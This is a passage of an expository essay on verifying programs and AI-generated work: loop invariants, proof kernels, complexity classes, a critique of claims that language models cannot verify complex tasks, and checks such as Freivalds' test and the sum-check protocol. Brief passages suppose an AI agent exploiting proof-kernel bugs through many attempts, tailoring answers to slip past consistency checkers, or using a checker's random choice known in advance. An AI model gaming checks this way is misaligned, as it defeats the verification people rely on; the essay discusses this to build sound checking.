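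The three conditions don't show that the loop ever ends. The guide to Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, points out that the invariant would still pass if the whole body of the loop were deleted, because a loop that changes nothing preserves the invariant. To prove termination, whoever writes the proof names a quantity that gets smaller on every pass and can't go below some limit. For the summing program this is n − i. It starts at n, falls by 1 on each pass, and by the invariant is never negative, so the loop ends after exactly n passes. The University of Scranton's *SE 504 Formal Methods and Models* lists this as two more conditions, that the quantity is positive whenever the loop is about to run again and that each pass reduces it, so a complete proof of a loop has five conditions.

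Termination matters for the logic as well as for the user. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel* gives the example of a function defined by f(i) = f(i) + 1. A program computing f would run forever. If a verification tool accepted the definition as a true equation, anyone could subtract f(i) from both sides and prove that 0 = 1. In most systems, every other statement follows from that, including the correctness of any program. Verus therefore rejects recursive definitions unless the programmer shows that they terminate.

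The proof above is valid for whole numbers of any size, so it would miss an overflow in a program that stores s in a fixed number of bits. The version in the Verus guide stores s in 32 bits, which can hold values only up to 4,294,967,295, and the sum exceeds that limit once n reaches 92,682. Verus requires the programmer to prove that additions don't overflow, so the guide adds the precondition that the final sum is less than 2^32.

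### Automatic solvers and proof kernels

Once someone has written the invariant, a computer can produce the conditions. Course notes from the University of Washington describe applying the rules as mechanical and choosing the invariant as the part that needs human judgment. A program called a verification condition generator does the mechanical part. It turns the code and its precondition, postcondition and invariants into logical formulas that together imply the program is correct. For the summing program, one formula would be that for all whole numbers i, n and s, if s = i(i + 1)/2, i ≤ n and i < n, then s + i + 1 = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2 and i + 1 ≤ n.

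To prove the formulas, Dafny and Verus pass them to an SMT solver, an automatic tool that combines logical search with built-in procedures for arithmetic and other common subjects. The solver looks for values that would make a formula false, and if it can show that there are none, the formula is proved. Dafny users often write only the specification and the invariants, with no proof steps.

The user has to trust a lot of software, though. If the condition generator leaves out a condition, or the solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, an incorrect program can pass. A talk from the developers of Lean describes Dafny's trusted base as "vast". According to the talk, de Moura, who created the solver Z3 before he started Lean, was dissatisfied with solvers for verifying whole programs because minor edits to the code could break the proofs. Someone has to spend time repairing a broken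 proof, although it doesn't let an incorrect program pass.

In Lean and Rocq, by contrast, the author's commands build a proof object, which is a complete record of the proof down to the individual rules. The kernel then checks this record step by step. For the summing program, the record would contain the use of induction and the justification for each line of algebra. Instead of writing it by hand, the author uses tactics, which are small programs that construct pieces of it, for example by simplifying an equation. Tactics and the large body of software that runs them can contain mistakes, but the kernel rejects any invalid record they produce. Users of proof assistants therefore had a way to deal with untrusted authors long before AI agents began writing proofs.

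This approach has been slow and labor-intensive. According to the Lean talk, generating verification conditions inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far", in Rocq or in Lean. In a small test on programs made of repeated additions and subtractions, the running time of Lean's usual framework grew faster than the length of the program. The developers wrote a new framework whose running time grew only in proportion to program length, up to the largest size they tried.

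They also moved Velvet, a Dafny-style tool that runs inside Lean, to the new framework. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny. In preliminary results after the move, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three. Lean also has a tactic, grind, that uses ideas from SMT solvers but produces an ordinary proof for the kernel to check. It may therefore be possible to combine the convenience of a solver with the small trusted base of a kernel, although 27 benchmarks chosen by one side's developers are weak evidence.

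### Small checkers and proof-carrying code

The idea of trusting only a small checker is about as old as proof assistants. In 1967, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began Automath, a project in which authors wrote complete proofs in a formal language and a program checked them. The program was fairly simple, so anyone who distrusted it could write another.

In the early 1970s, Robin Milner and his colleagues at Stanford and Edinburgh found a way to do without the written record. Their system, LCF, made "theorem" a data type, and the programming language allowed only a few functions, one for each rule of inference, to create data of that type. Users could add any code they liked, but that code could obtain a theorem only by calling those functions, so every theorem in the computer's memory had to come from the rules.

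Isabelle follows Milner's design, while Lean and Rocq keep proof objects as de Bruijn did. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that proof objects are unnecessary and compares them to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown. He also thinks the systems that use them put too much into their kernels. For example, Lean's kernel has built-in rules for recursive data, while Isabelle derives such rules outside its kernel from more basic axioms, so a mistake there can't lead to a contradiction. He was writing just after a fault in Lean's kernel had allowed a false disproof of a famous conjecture, which gives some support to his complaint about large kernels.

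His case against proof objects seems weaker when a stranger wrote the proof. A theorem in Milner's sense exists only inside a running program, so the stranger can't send it to anyone. Anyone else who wanted the theorem would have to rerun the commands that produced it, which may include the stranger's own code. A proof object is just data, so they could check it without running any of that code.

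The recipients in Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) are in this position. Necula and Lee had shown the year before that an operating system could accept network filters from outsiders if each came with a proof of safety. The 1997 paper explains the checking in more detail, proves that the method is sound, and adds a case study in which outsiders extend the software that runs programs in the language ML.

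The sender marks an invariant in each loop. The recipient then goes through the machine code once and computes the verification condition itself, because a dishonest sender could otherwise attach a valid proof of something irrelevant. The recipient then checks that the proof establishes this condition. The recipient doesn't have to trust the invariants either, because if one is false, the condition will be false too, and in a sound system no proof of it exists.

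Necula's checker was small, and he reported that a simple version of its core took only a couple of pages of code. The proofs also removed the need for run-time safety checks. Packet filters that came with proofs ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters for the BSD Packet Filter, whose interpreter ran them one instruction at a time and checked memory references as it went.

In the ML case study, the outsider's code was a machine-code function that added up the numbers in a list. The policy required the function to read only memory it was allowed to read and to return an integer. The policy did not require the integer to be the sum, so a function that always returned 0 would also have passed.

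Necula identified finding invariants as the main difficulty in certifying programs in general. He doubted that his method of proving programs after writing them would scale to programs of realistic size, and he hoped that compilers would generate the proofs as they translated the code. AI agents offer another way to produce the proofs, and the recipient's side needs no change because it never depended on who or what the sender was.

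### Invented steps and rejected proofs

A language model writing a proof may cite a lemma that doesn't exist or take a step that doesn't follow. Kleppmann considers this harmless when a proof checker is used, since it rejects the invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, asks who will check an AI's proofs if it can get a proof wrong as easily as a program, and answers that Lean, Rocq and Isabelle will.

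Retrying was a serious problem with tests, because every wrong program had some chance of passing. With a sound proof checker that chance is zero, however many attempts the agent makes. Hidden tests lose their value when the author learns which ones failed, but error messages that show exactly why a proof failed help the agent find a valid one without making an invalid one more likely to pass.

This depends on the checker being sound and the statement staying fixed. If a kernel has a fault, millions of attempts may well expose it. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It recommends a stricter check for these than the editor's check marks. The manual also notes that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not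 that the statement is the intended one.

A rejection is much less informative than an acceptance. According to the Dafny guide, a verification error usually means either that the code doesn't match the specification or that Dafny isn't "clever" enough to prove that it does, and it can be difficult to tell which.

In one of the guide's examples, a function takes numbers x and y and returns x + y as "more" and x − y as "less". Dafny correctly rejects the claim that "less" is smaller than x, because y might be negative or zero. Adding the precondition that y is greater than 0 fixes the problem.

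In another example, Dafny rejects a true claim. A function returns the absolute value of a number, and its only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. A programmer then calls it on 3 and claims that the result is 3. Dafny rejects the claim because it checks calling code against only the function's postcondition, not the code inside the function. This keeps verification fast and lets programmers rewrite a function without rechecking everything that calls it. Strengthening the postcondition fixes the problem without changing the code that runs.

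An author whose proof fails can also change the program to make it easier to prove. Necula suggested having the program check that an array position exists just before using it. The check slows the program slightly, but proving the program safe no longer requires a difficult argument about which positions can occur. An agent could do the same whenever it can't find a proof.

Even a specific counterexample from a solver may not reveal a fault in the program. Suppose the programmer leaves i ≤ n out of the summing program's invariant. A solver could then return the counterexample n = 10, i = 12, s = 78, where the invariant is true and the loop has ended, but s is not 55. The program never reaches that state, because i stops at 10. The programmer can check whether the counterexample reveals a real fault by running the program with n = 10, which returns 55.

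## How computational complexity limits finding and checking proofs

A checker can accept only a proof that somebody has found, and it must check the whole proof in a reasonable time. Many correct programs have proofs too hard to find, and some may have only proofs too long to check. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input.

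### Four classes of verification problem

A problem is in the class P if some program can solve it in at most n^k steps, where n is the length of the input and k is a fixed number such as 2 or 3. Computer scientists treat these problems as feasible because powers of n grow slowly compared with exponentials such as 2^n. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to do 2^100 steps. Running a circuit on one given input is in P, and so is checking a proof in which every step is written out.

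Suppose a chip designer wants to know whether any input breaks a circuit, for example by turning on two green lights that should never be on together. With 100 input wires, there are 2^100 inputs to try. But if someone finds a bad input, the designer can confirm it by running the circuit once. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate, such as the bad input here, that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

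Now suppose the designer has a faster version of the circuit and wants to know whether it always agrees with the old one. One input on which they differ would prove that they don't, but if they do always agree, there may be no comparably short proof. This problem belongs to coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. Many verification questions are of this kind, because they are about whether something is true for every input.

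Other systems, such as railway signals or network protocols, run indefinitely. Their specifications are often temporal, for example that every request eventually gets an answer. Checking such a property of a finite system, given the program that describes it, is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve using memory at most a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. Even a fault may have no short demonstration. For example, if a system fails when a 100-bit counter reaches its maximum, the run leading to the failure is about 10^30 steps long.

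Every problem in P is also in both NP and coNP, and every problem in NP or coNP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers think the four classes are different, but nobody has even proved that P differs from NP.

The usual obstacle to checking temporal properties is state explosion. A program's state is the combined values of all its variables. A program with 100 variables of 32 bits each has 3,200 bits of state, so it has 2^3200 possible states, or about 10^963. Each extra bit doubles the number. Tools called model checkers handle large sets of states together instead of visiting them one at a time, but they can still run out of time or memory on big designs.

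An author can spare the checker most of this work. If the property is that something bad never happens, the author can supply an invariant that excludes the bad states, and the checker only has to confirm the same three conditions as for the summing program's loop. These conditions concern a single step for all possible values, so checking them is in coNP, and the checker no longer has to follow the system through its states. If the author also supplies full proofs of the three conditions, checking those proofs is in P. Somebody still has to find the invariant and the proofs, and both may be enormous.

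### Searching for a proof of limited length

A computer can be asked whether a given statement has a proof of at most n steps in some formal system, where each step is of limited length. This question is in NP because a checker can go through any such proof in a time that is at most a fixed power of n. Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann in a 1956 letter how fast a machine could answer essentially this question. A computer could in principle try every text of the permitted length, but the number of texts grows exponentially with n. Without the limit n, a search for a proof that doesn't exist might never end.

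If P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He recalls a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including P versus NP. The joke was that whoever proved P = NP would collect seven million, because they could use the result to solve the other six.

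P = NP would also put coNP inside P, so a computer could determine in polynomial time whether two circuits always agree. It might not help with checking temporal properties, since PSPACE could still be larger than P. Nor would it help with a theorem whose shortest proof has 10^100 steps. The algorithm might also be too slow to use, because a running time of n^100 is polynomial but comes to 10^300 steps for n = 1,000.

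If P is not equal to NP, no program can quickly find every short proof, but a program may still find many of the proofs people want. In 2022 Fortnow argued that machine learning was on its way to delivering the benefits of P = NP without destroying cryptography, as P = NP largely would. Even so, he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. By November 2026 AI was finding such proofs itself, and he asked what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they couldn't already do.

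That may be slightly too optimistic about proofs. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the OpenAI model that produced hundreds of new mathematical results in October solved under 10% of the problems it received. A low rate is unsurprising for open problems, and proving that a typical web server handles its requests properly is presumably much easier. Complexity theory doesn't predict how often a search will succeed on either kind of problem, because its classes describe the worst case.

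### Truths that may have no short proof

The best-understood examples of long proofs come from resolution, a simple proof system that underlies most of the solvers described earlier. Its only rule is that "A or x" and "B or not x" imply "A or B". For example, "x or y" and "x or not y" imply "x".

The pigeonhole formulas state that each of n + 1 pigeons sits in one of n holes and that no two pigeons share a hole. This is obviously impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proof of this impossibility grows exponentially with n. *PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) points out that the same formulas have polynomial-length proofs in a system called cutting planes.

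In cutting planes, the conditions become inequalities between whole numbers, and the rules allow people to add them, multiply them, and divide and round. Let a, b and c each be 1 if a particular pigeon sits in a particular hole, and 0 if it doesn't. Since no two pigeons share the hole,

a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1, and b + c ≤ 1.

Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≤ 3, and dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≤ 1.5. Since a + b + c is a whole number, it is at most 1. Similar steps include the other pigeons one at a time, until the proof establishes that the hole contains at most one pigeon. Adding the inequalities for all n holes then gives at most n pigeons, which contradicts the n + 1 at the start. Resolution has no rule for adding inequalities, so its proofs can't use this method.

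A statement may therefore have only long proofs in one system and short ones in another. In a proof assistant, a person can prove the pigeonhole principle for every n at once by induction, in a few lines. But switching to a better system is unlikely to always help. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, then no proof system with an efficient checker has short proofs for all pairs of equivalent circuits, meaning circuits that give the same output on every input. For any exponent k, there will be equivalent pairs whose shortest proof of equivalence is longer than the kth power of their size.

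Some proofs that people want are very long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². They showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be colored red or blue so that no triple is all one color, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Their proof that 7,825 is impossible took up about 200 terabytes. There are about 10^2355 ways to color 7,825 numbers, so the proof is tiny compared with a list of all the cases, and a computer could check it. Nobody knows whether a short proof exists.

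Checking such proofs isn't always faster than finding them. Szeider wrote a tool that brings proofs from a cutting-planes solver into Lean. In the largest case in one set of tests, the solver took 29 seconds to establish that among any six points in a particular network of 101 points, at least two are directly linked. Checking the resulting proof of about 63,000 lines took 200 seconds. When no solution exists, the proof is more or less a record of the solver's search, so the checker has to repeat much of that work. The solver is also fast because of years of optimization, whereas Szeider designed the checker so that he could prove it sound. A few extra minutes of checking seems worthwhile to avoid trusting the solver, but checking these proofs isn't dramatically faster than finding them, as it can be with a certificate for a "yes" answer.

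### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Much of what researchers believe about the difficulty of these problems rests on unproved assumptions. In October 2026, AI refuted one of the best-known assumptions, which concerned 3-SAT. This is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "x or not y or z", each with at most three parts. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

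Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2^n attempts. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that needs about 1.618^n steps. By August 2026 the record was about 1.307^n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 variables, that is about 400 billion steps instead of 10^30. But every improvement left the running time exponential, and in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

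OpenAI and Anthropic both published AI-written algorithms faster than this. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, while generating 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n as n grows. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether any exist.

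Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the time bound in OpenAI's paper. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^O(n × log log n / √log n),

where O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, which is enough to refute ETH. Both companies formalized their results in Lean, and people soon found simpler arguments. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

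But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Suppose the hidden multiplier is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. For n = 2^256, or about 10^77 variables, log n is 256, its square root is 16, and log log n is 8. The exponent is then n/2, still worse than the old record of about 0.39n. The real threshold is far higher. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm does nothing but exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, which includes every input a computer could store.

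Practical solvers therefore gain nothing from the new algorithm. They mostly use conflict-driven clause learning, which records the reason for each dead end to avoid repeating it. This method often handles industrial problems with huge numbers of variables, even though it takes exponential time in the worst case. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat it.

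The refutation matters more for what researchers can no longer infer. They had used ETH, and a stronger version called SETH, to argue that many other problems are hard. SETH is that as the conditions are allowed more parts, the time needed approaches 2^n. It implies ETH, so it fails too. Here are some of the conclusions that have lost their support:

- Finding the largest group of points in a network that all have direct links to one another takes time exponential in the number of points.
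- Finding such a group with k members among n points takes roughly n^k steps, so trying every possible group is close to the best method.
- Finding two lists of zeros and ones, among n lists, that never have a 1 in the same position takes about n² steps, even when the lists are fairly short.
- Computing the smallest number of edits that turn one text into another takes about n² steps.

Any of these may still be true, but people who believe them need another reason. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow conceded that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future, and the assumptions lasted another ten years.

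*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Bill Gasarch, Computational Complexity, 2026) describes two similar assumptions that failed at about the same time. Researchers had conjectured that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes essentially n² steps, and that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes essentially n³. Anthropic found an algorithm that solves the first problem in about n^1.9992 steps and another that solves the second in about n^2.9995 when the distances are whole numbers. For a network of a million points, the second algorithm would save less than 1% of the steps even if it had no extra overhead.

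P versus NP remains open. Fortnow explains that the new algorithm does not help with the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many new variables. Before the refutations, Gasarch had noted that people believed all these assumptions partly because many had failed to find a faster method. That evidence now looks weaker. He finds another reason to believe P ≠ NP more compelling, which is that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. He knew of no comparable theorem supporting ETH.

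None of this weakens the guarantee that a proof checker provides. Cryptography depends on certain problems being hard, but a sound checker rejects invalid proofs however easy it is to find valid ones. If someone proved P = NP, proofs would be easier to find, and the same checkers could still be used to verify them.

### The argument that language models cannot verify complex work

Some people have concluded from complexity theory that AI agents can neither do complex work nor check it. The best-known version of this argument is Sikka and Sikka's *Hallucination Stations* (2025), which attracted little attention until Wired wrote about it in 2026. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, told the magazine, "There is no way they can be reliable" (quoted in Briefly's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up*). Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable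 of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* brought the claim to a wider audience and described the supposed limit as pretty low.

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Given N tokens of input, a language model performs about N² × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. This amount doesn't depend on what the input asks for.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that.
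3. Nothing can correctly complete a task in fewer steps than the task needs.
4. Therefore a language model, or an agent built on one, will get such tasks wrong or be right only by accident.
5. Checking an answer to such a task generally needs at least as many operations as the task itself.
6. Therefore agents can't reliably check each other's work on such tasks either.

Sikka and Sikka base their claim that some tasks need more operations on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. According to the theorem, computers can solve more problems when given enough extra time. Sikka and Sikka conclude from this that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" when its prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is less than N.

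That conclusion is much too strong. The hierarchy theorem describes how running times grow as inputs get longer without limit, so it doesn't give a size at which a particular model must fail. In the paper's measurement, the small model Llama-3.2-3B performed 109 billion operations on any input of 17 tokens. If n is less than 17, n³ is at most 4,096, so if the model got the task wrong, a lack of operations wouldn't be the reason.

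The theorem also doesn't identify which tasks are hard. Its proof constructs a problem to defeat every faster program, much as Strachey constructed a program to defeat any halting checker. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) urges care in drawing practical conclusions from earlier impossibility theorems built this way, and the same caution seems right here. For their everyday examples, Sikka and Sikka instead use the running times of familiar algorithms. They say that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points takes at least n³ steps, but Anthropic's algorithm has since disproved this for whole-number distances. Their example of multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers) uses the schoolbook method, which takes n³ multiplications. Faster methods have existed since 1969, and in October 2026 OpenAI's model found one that takes about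 n^2.25 steps, as Computational Complexity reports.

A more basic objection is that N² × d is roughly the number of operations in one pass through the model, and a model makes another pass for every token it writes, so an agent that writes for longer does more computation. At Llama's rate of about 6 billion operations per token, the 14 million tokens that Claude wrote in finding its 3-SAT algorithm would take about 9 × 10^16 operations, and Claude is probably far larger than Llama.

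Sikka and Sikka anticipate this reply. They answer that each pass has the same limit as before, and that a single step of the reasoning may need more computation than one pass can provide. But a computer's processor does very little in each step and still carries out long computations, because people can break them into small steps. Sikka and Sikka also argue that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. This is true of tasks such as listing every possible sentence of a given length, where the answer itself is exponentially long, but no computer can finish those tasks either.

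Length does create a different problem, which the paper's argument doesn't depend on. If a model makes a mistake in one step out of a thousand and never notices, its chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake is about 1 in 22,000. This is a better reason to doubt that agents can be reliable than the hierarchy theorem is, and a good reason to have something other than the model check the result.

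Agents also use tools. An agent asked to multiply two large matrices can write a short program and have the computer perform the billion multiplications. Similarly, an agent that sends a proof to Lean doesn't need enough operations of its own to verify it. Sikka and Sikka state their theorem for agents as well as models, but their proof counts only the operations inside the model. They accept that several models working together can do more than a single model, and they mention efforts to combine models with more rigorous methods. The paper therefore supports the headlines much less than its theorem suggests.

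A model that has to answer "correct" or "incorrect" immediately, without working anything out, can perform only a limited number of operations. If confirming the answer takes more operations than that, the model's verdict is a guess.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

The most important claim for untrusted work is that checking it generally takes as much computation as doing it. Sikka and Sikka defend this claim with the traveling salesperson problem. To verify that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, their verifier compares it with every other route, about 6 × 10^16 in all. But they reach this number by not allowing the verifier any precomputed bounds or shortcuts. According to *Computational Complexity*, the best algorithms for the problem take roughly 2^n steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about a million steps, or a few hundred million with the smaller factors included,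 which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

With larger numbers of cities, it can be hard to check that a route is the shortest. The claim covers every possible route, just as the claim that two circuits always agree covers every input, and nobody knows how to give a short certificate for every such case. If the customer asks only for a route under 1,000 kilometers, the checker just has to confirm that the route visits every city and add up the distances. The amount of computation needed for checking can therefore depend on how the specification is worded.

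Matrix multiplication, the paper's other main example, fits within the paper's own limit. Two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices contain two million numbers, so if they are in the prompt, N is at least two million and N² alone is at least four trillion. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast, now well-known way to check a claimed product without redoing the multiplication.

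Suppose an agent claims that C is the product of A and B, where all three are n by n matrices. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r and then A by the result to get A(Br), and compares this with Cr. If C is the true product, the two are equal. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, and the checker does this three times. For n = 1,000, one round takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

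For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent has written 51 in place of 50. If the checker picks r = (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), while Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. If it picks r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the checker misses the error. Two of the four possible lists, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

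A wrong matrix of any size passes one round with a probability of at most one half. To see why, let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some entry that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. The checker accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr is

D_ij × r_j + (terms that don't involve r_j).

Suppose the checker has picked every entry of r except r_j. Changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this sum by D_ij, which isn't zero, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values. Since the checker picks each value with probability one half, it misses the error at most half the time.

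If the checker repeats the test 20 times with a new random r each time, a wrong matrix passes every round with a probability of at most 2^-20, or slightly less than one in a million. This bound, called the soundness error, doesn't depend on how the agent produced C or what kind of mistakes it tends to make, unlike failure rates from ordinary testing. The 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the billion.

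The checker must use exact arithmetic, because rounding could make equal answers look different. It must also pick r after the agent has committed to C. If the agent had access to r = (1, 0) beforehand, it could put any values in the second column of C without affecting the check.

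## Checking by random sampling and by questioning the prover

Freivalds' check lets a user rely on a matrix product without trusting the program or AI agent that computed it. Computer scientists have found similar checks for a wide range of problems. The simplest need no randomness, because the answer comes with a certificate that proves it correct.

### Certifying algorithms

Suppose a program has to determine whether the points of a network can be colored with two colors so that every link joins points of different colors. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues point out in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) that a user who gets only a yes or no can't tell whether a bug affected the answer. A certifying program supplies the coloring with a "yes" and an odd cycle with a "no". An odd cycle is a closed loop with an odd number of links, such as three points A, B and C that all link to one another.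 If A is red, B must be blue and C must be red, but C links back to A.

To find the cycle, the program colors one point red, its neighbors blue, their neighbors red, and so on, recording which point each color came from. If it finds a link between two points of the same color, it follows both trails back until they meet. The lengths of the trails are both even or both odd, so with the extra link they form a cycle of odd length.

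The checker only has to confirm that the loop exists in the network and that its length is odd. The user relies only on the fact that a loop of odd length rules out a two-coloring. A harder theorem, that every network without a two-coloring contains such a loop, explains why the program can always find a certificate, but the user doesn't need to know it.

Greatest common divisors also have short certificates. If a program answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, it can add the numbers −1 and 3, because

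−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The checker confirms that this sum is correct and that 6 divides both numbers.

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory course. They also prove that nearly any program has a certifying version that is about as fast, but the construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, which most users lack.

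Some AI-written results are easier to check than others. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a faster attack on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code on a smaller version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check, presumably because nobody can run the attack to the end.

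### Asking a program other questions

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan found a way to check programs that return only an answer. Their program checkers call the program again on other, partly random inputs. A checker almost certainly accepts if the program is right on every input, and almost certainly rejects if the program is wrong on the user's input.

One of their checkers is for programs that determine whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. A matching of the labels certifies a "same" answer, but nobody knows a short certificate for every "different" answer. When the program answers "different", the checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two networks, shuffles its labels, and runs the program on the shuffled copy and the first network. If the two networks are different, a correct program answers "same" exactly when the coin chose the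 first. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin, so the program gives the expected answer only half the time. As with Freivalds' check, repeating the test makes a wrong answer very unlikely to pass.

Blum and Kannan assumed that a program's reply to a question doesn't depend on earlier questions. An AI agent that remembers the conversation breaks this assumption. The network check still works, because remembering earlier rounds doesn't reveal the new coin flip. But some other checkers look for contradictions between a program's answers, and an agent could avoid contradictions by adjusting each answer to fit the previous ones.

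### Interactive proofs and the sum-check protocol

An interactive proof allows for such an opponent. The prover has unlimited computing power and may use any strategy, while the verifier must run in polynomial time and can use random numbers. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim with high probability (completeness). No prover can get a false claim accepted with a probability above the soundness error. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, introduced the idea in 1985. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. The theory's guarantees therefore don't automatically extend to a person questioning a chatbot, who may make mistakes when tired.

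The most useful interactive proof is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. It lets a verifier check a sum with far too many terms to add up. Suppose a prover claims that exactly four combinations of true and false for x, y and z satisfy both "x or y" and "not x or z". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the first condition becomes x + y − xy, which is 1 when the condition is satisfied and 0 when it isn't. The second becomes 1 − x + xz. The product

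g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz)

is therefore 1 for each solution and 0 otherwise, and the number of solutions is the sum of g over all eight combinations. The verifier could easily add eight numbers, but with 100 variables there would be 2^100. The protocol makes use of the fact that g also has values for numbers other than 0 and 1.

1. The prover sends 2 + x − x² as the sum of g over the four combinations of y and z. The verifier computes its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 4. It then picks a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 for x, say 10. The polynomial gives −88, so the prover must now show that the four values of g(10, y, z) add up to −88.
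2. The prover sends −80 + 72y as the sum over z. Its values at 0 and 1 are −80 and −8, which add up to −88. The verifier picks y = 7, and the new target is 424.
3. The prover sends 477 − 530z. Its values at 0 and 1 are 477 and −53, which add up to 424. The verifier picks z = 4, which gives −1,643.
4. The verifier computes g(10, 7, 4) without help. It is (10 + 7 − 70)(1 − 10 + 40) = −53 × 31 = −1,643, so the verifier accepts.

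If the prover claims that there are five solutions, it has to send a false polynomial in step 1, such as 2 + 2x − x², because the true one gives a total of 4. The verifier rejects polynomials of a higher degree than g allows, so the false one is at most quadratic and has the same value as the true one for at most two values of x. The verifier's random pick has at most a 2 in 1,000 chance of being one of these. Otherwise the prover is left with another false claim, such as −78 instead of −88 at x = 10. In steps 2 and 3 the polynomials are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once, so each step adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the prover's chance of success. The soundness error is therefore at most 0.4%, and picking from a billion billion numbers would reduce it to about 4 in a billion billion.

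The protocol takes one round per variable and then one evaluation of the polynomial, as ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR* explains. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a list of conditions has no solution, even if every written proof of this is exponentially long. But the prover still has to compute the sums, which no computer could do term by term for 100 variables.

### IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem

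Soon after the discovery of sum-check, Adi Shamir proved that IP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs, equals PSPACE. In principle, then, a weak checker can verify a strong AI's answer to any question in PSPACE, such as whether a finite system ever violates its temporal specification. The checker doesn't need to understand how the AI found the answer. But its questions must be random. If the prover could predict them, it could write down all its replies beforehand, and the conversation would amount to an ordinary certificate, which is available only for problems in NP.

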